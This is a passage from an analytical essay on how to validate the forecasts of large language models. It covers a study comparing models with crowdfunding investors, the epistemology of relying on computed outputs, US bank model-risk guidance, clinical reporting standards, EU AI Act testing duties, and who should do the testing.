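The gap between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). The gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and the researchers identified Gemini as the best of about 20 models only after seeing the results. The average correlation for 19 of the models was 0.51, so a firm that had picked one at random could have expected to do only a little better than the best investor. General ability wasn't a reliable way to choose either, since Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom. In a second test on 26 projects, without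 human participants, the leading models mostly did well again, though their scores were lower.

The setting also favoured the LLMs. People and models saw only a 500-word summary written by another LLM, without pictures, backers' comments or the amount raised so far, and the investors couldn't use a search engine. Investors would normally use all of these, and a well-equipped LLM system could too.

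The ranking also counts mistakes that might not matter to an investor. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so most of the money went to a few of them. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. Several LLMs' top fives also passed 83%. For someone choosing five projects to back, the managers' ranking would have been about as useful as a good LLM's, despite being poor overall.

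### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Csaszar and colleagues averaged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, and the result scored 0.67, much better than the investor's 0.45 but slightly worse than Gemini alone. They describe this as a failure of human-AI teams to beat the best model, but the investor and the LLM made their judgments separately and never worked together. *AI-Augmented Predictions* measured whether an LLM helps a person, while the Michigan study mainly measured whether a person helps an LLM, so both results can be right.

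A formula shows when averaging helps. If two forecasters' standardised scores have correlations a and b with the outcome, and r with each other, their average has the correlation

(a + b) ÷ √(2(1 + r))

With a = 0.74 and b = 0.45, a combined score of 0.67 implies that r was about 0.58, though this is approximate because the study used rankings. Averaging would have beaten Gemini alone only if r had been below about 0.29. The investor's ranking was less accurate than Gemini's and mostly matched it, so it added almost no new information. An employee with information the model lacks, such as a supplier's plan to close a factory, could still improve a forecast.

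The dates of the studies also matter, because GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access in 2023 and its users may have known more than it did about current events. Schoenegger and colleagues thought that LLM assistants would probably help people more as the models improved. But they added that forecasting might follow the pattern of chess, where people could usefully assist computers for about ten years before the computers became too strong. The benefit of keeping a person involved would then be temporary. No one has shown that LLMs are already too strong for people to assist them in forecasting generally. In an ordinary office, people will also adjust an LLM's forecasts when they disagree with them, and neither study measured whether those adjustments help.

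### Users and stakes as part of reliability

The same LLM can therefore lead to different errors depending on who uses it and how. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) makes this its main objection to computational reliabilism, the view Durán defends. It argues that a program's output justifies a belief only if the whole process is reliable, including how the user interprets the output.

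Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a rescue robot that identifies objects and reports "door, 100%". An inexperienced police officer might conclude that the object is certainly a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits would be more cautious. The robot also maps radiation, but it is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, and an officer who doesn't know this could enter a contaminated laboratory that looks safe on the map. The program's accuracy would be the same for both users. Schmidt and Blatt agree that this accuracy still matters, but it doesn't measure how often a particular group of users will end up with false beliefs.

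They also argue that the required accuracy depends on the stakes. Someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays may know this well enough if a mistake would cost her a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes can affect what a person knows. A forecaster's client doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the consequences of an error determine how accurate a forecast must be for her decision, as they did for the pump manager.

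A developer can measure an LLM's Brier score without involving customers, but that score may not reflect how good a bank's loan officers' decisions are after they read the LLM's explanations. Measuring that requires testing the LLM with loan officers.

### What US bank supervisors expect

Banks have long used models to predict defaults and losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued detailed guidance on testing such models, known as SR 11-7. Under this guidance, banks should have models validated by people independent of the builders, compare predictions with outcomes, and keep monitoring models in use.

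The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

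The new guidance keeps the central idea of comparing a model's outputs with what happened, known as outcomes analysis. According to the guidance, banks should also assess whether a model's design makes sense, but comparing it with other models may be more practical than examining its theory. Validation normally comes before the first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank limits that use or watches the model more closely.

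However, a footnote excludes generative AI (including LLMs) and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank would therefore find advice on validating a small feedforward network that predicts loan defaults, but none written for an LLM doing the same job. This resembles the line Denning draws, but the supervisors don't say that LLMs can't be validated. They say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for systems the guidance leaves out. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to work out the risks themselves.

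The guidance is more helpful about models that banks buy. It acknowledges that a seller might withhold the code, data and method, but says the buyer or an outside party should still validate the product. A comparison by IBM, which sells AI systems to banks, describes the 2011 version as more detailed on this point. That version recommended other ways to validate a model when a bank couldn't see the code, along with tests on the bank's own outcomes.

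A bank could apply the same method to an LLM voluntarily. It could record the LLM's forecasts for new loans, wait to see which borrowers default, and compare the errors with those of its existing credit score. It wouldn't need to check whether the training data contained the outcomes, because they wouldn't have happened when the LLM made its forecasts. But, as with the pump manager's bankruptcy forecasts, the seller may replace the model before the loan outcomes are known.

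Supervisors have still paid attention to LLMs since April. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the new guidance, announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that by June examiners were asking banks how they used AI in lending and whether they had "kill switches". Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported in October that they were also asking how banks limit and shut down AI agents. Both news reports rely on unnamed sources.

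State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have also become more specific. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and levels of risk.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that does cover generative AI and agents. It adds no new requirements for banks. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes 16 components, including permitted uses, human approval of important decisions, and ways to stop a system or reverse its actions. Most of the measures it describes are meant to keep an AI system within permitted limits. A bank could adopt all of them and still not know how often an LLM's forecasts of default are wrong.

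### Reporting clinical studies

Jack Gallifant and colleagues published TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for reporting medical research on LLMs, in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. It extends an older guideline for studies of clinical prediction models and has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. Researchers should report details such as the model's version, the prompts and settings, and the dates of the data they used, which help readers look for leakage.

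TRIPOD-LLM lists what researchers should report about a test, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require anyone to test a model before a hospital uses it. Researchers choose the test data. For a closed model, they can report the developer's stated training cutoff but usually can't confirm what the model was trained on.

A hospital considering an LLM can use a well-reported study to see whether the study's patients and model version match its own. It can then run the LLM on new patients without showing doctors the forecasts, and compare the forecasts with what happens. NYUTron's developers tested their readmission model prospectively in much this way. A hospital doesn't need the training data for such a test, but it does need enough patients, and a small clinic might wait years to see enough cases of an uncommon complication.

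### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some testing compulsory. Its accuracy rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or serve as safety components of medical devices. The rules would not cover the pump manager's forecasts of late deliveries.

Under the EU AI Act, the main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, using data relevant to the intended purpose and sufficiently representative. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, but the Act doesn't give a number. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider can assess its own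 compliance without an outside examiner.

A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system in its work, has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and report serious problems. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It doesn't have to repeat the provider's accuracy test. But a bank that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a credit-scoring system may itself become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

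These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A buyer in late 2026 therefore can't count on receiving an accuracy statement under these rules.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has separately required developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on their models and to publish a summary of the training content. These disclosures help a buyer understand a model's limits, but the summary won't show whether a particular court case or company report was in the training data. A buyer who needs to rule out leakage still has to test the model on private records or on events after its release.

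### Who should do the testing

Denning holds that people who use LLMs remain responsible for what they do with the output, which is a reasonable rule about blame. A lawyer who submits invented cases to a court can't blame the software, and she is best placed to look the cases up. But it doesn't follow that every lawyer should measure how often the software invents cases. A university or the seller can do that once and publish the result for all of them. Doctors are likewise responsible for what they prescribe, even though they don't run their own drug trials.

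The reliance experiments suggest that users are poor judges of when an LLM is right, which strengthens the case for outside testing. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that people who get reliable answers from an LLM have less reason to understand the subject themselves. If so, a reliable LLM could gradually weaken its users' ability to notice its mistakes. The argument is theoretical, but it raises a serious problem for any rule that makes users the final check. The paper recommends standards for individuals, organisations and lawmakers together.

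Only developers know what their models trained on and can keep a version available long enough for someone to test it. But they profit from good results and can choose which ones to publish. Schmidt and Blatt favour independent certifiers for a different reason. Most users, they argue, lack the technical knowledge to assess a system themselves and need experts they can trust. These certifiers would examine the system's design, its likely errors and the training users receive, and could run something like clinical trials, in which people use the system for its intended task.

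Certifiers would need access to information that developers may prefer to keep private. They would also have to work quickly, since a certificate is of little use once the developer has withdrawn the model. They couldn't test every purpose, so even if a certifier established that an LLM forecasts delivery delays well for large retailers, the pump manager would still have to find out whether it does so for her suppliers.

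Firms with similar questions could share the testing. Suppose ten manufacturers each have 20 orders a week and test the same LLM in the same way. If delays at one firm are unrelated to delays at the others, it would take them just over four weeks, instead of 43, to collect the 860 orders the pump manager needed. If strikes and storms affect all ten, so that any two orders from the same week are as closely related as two of her own from the same week, they would need about 4,800 orders, which would take 24 weeks. The result would also be an average over the ten firms, so each would have to check that its own orders weren't an exception.
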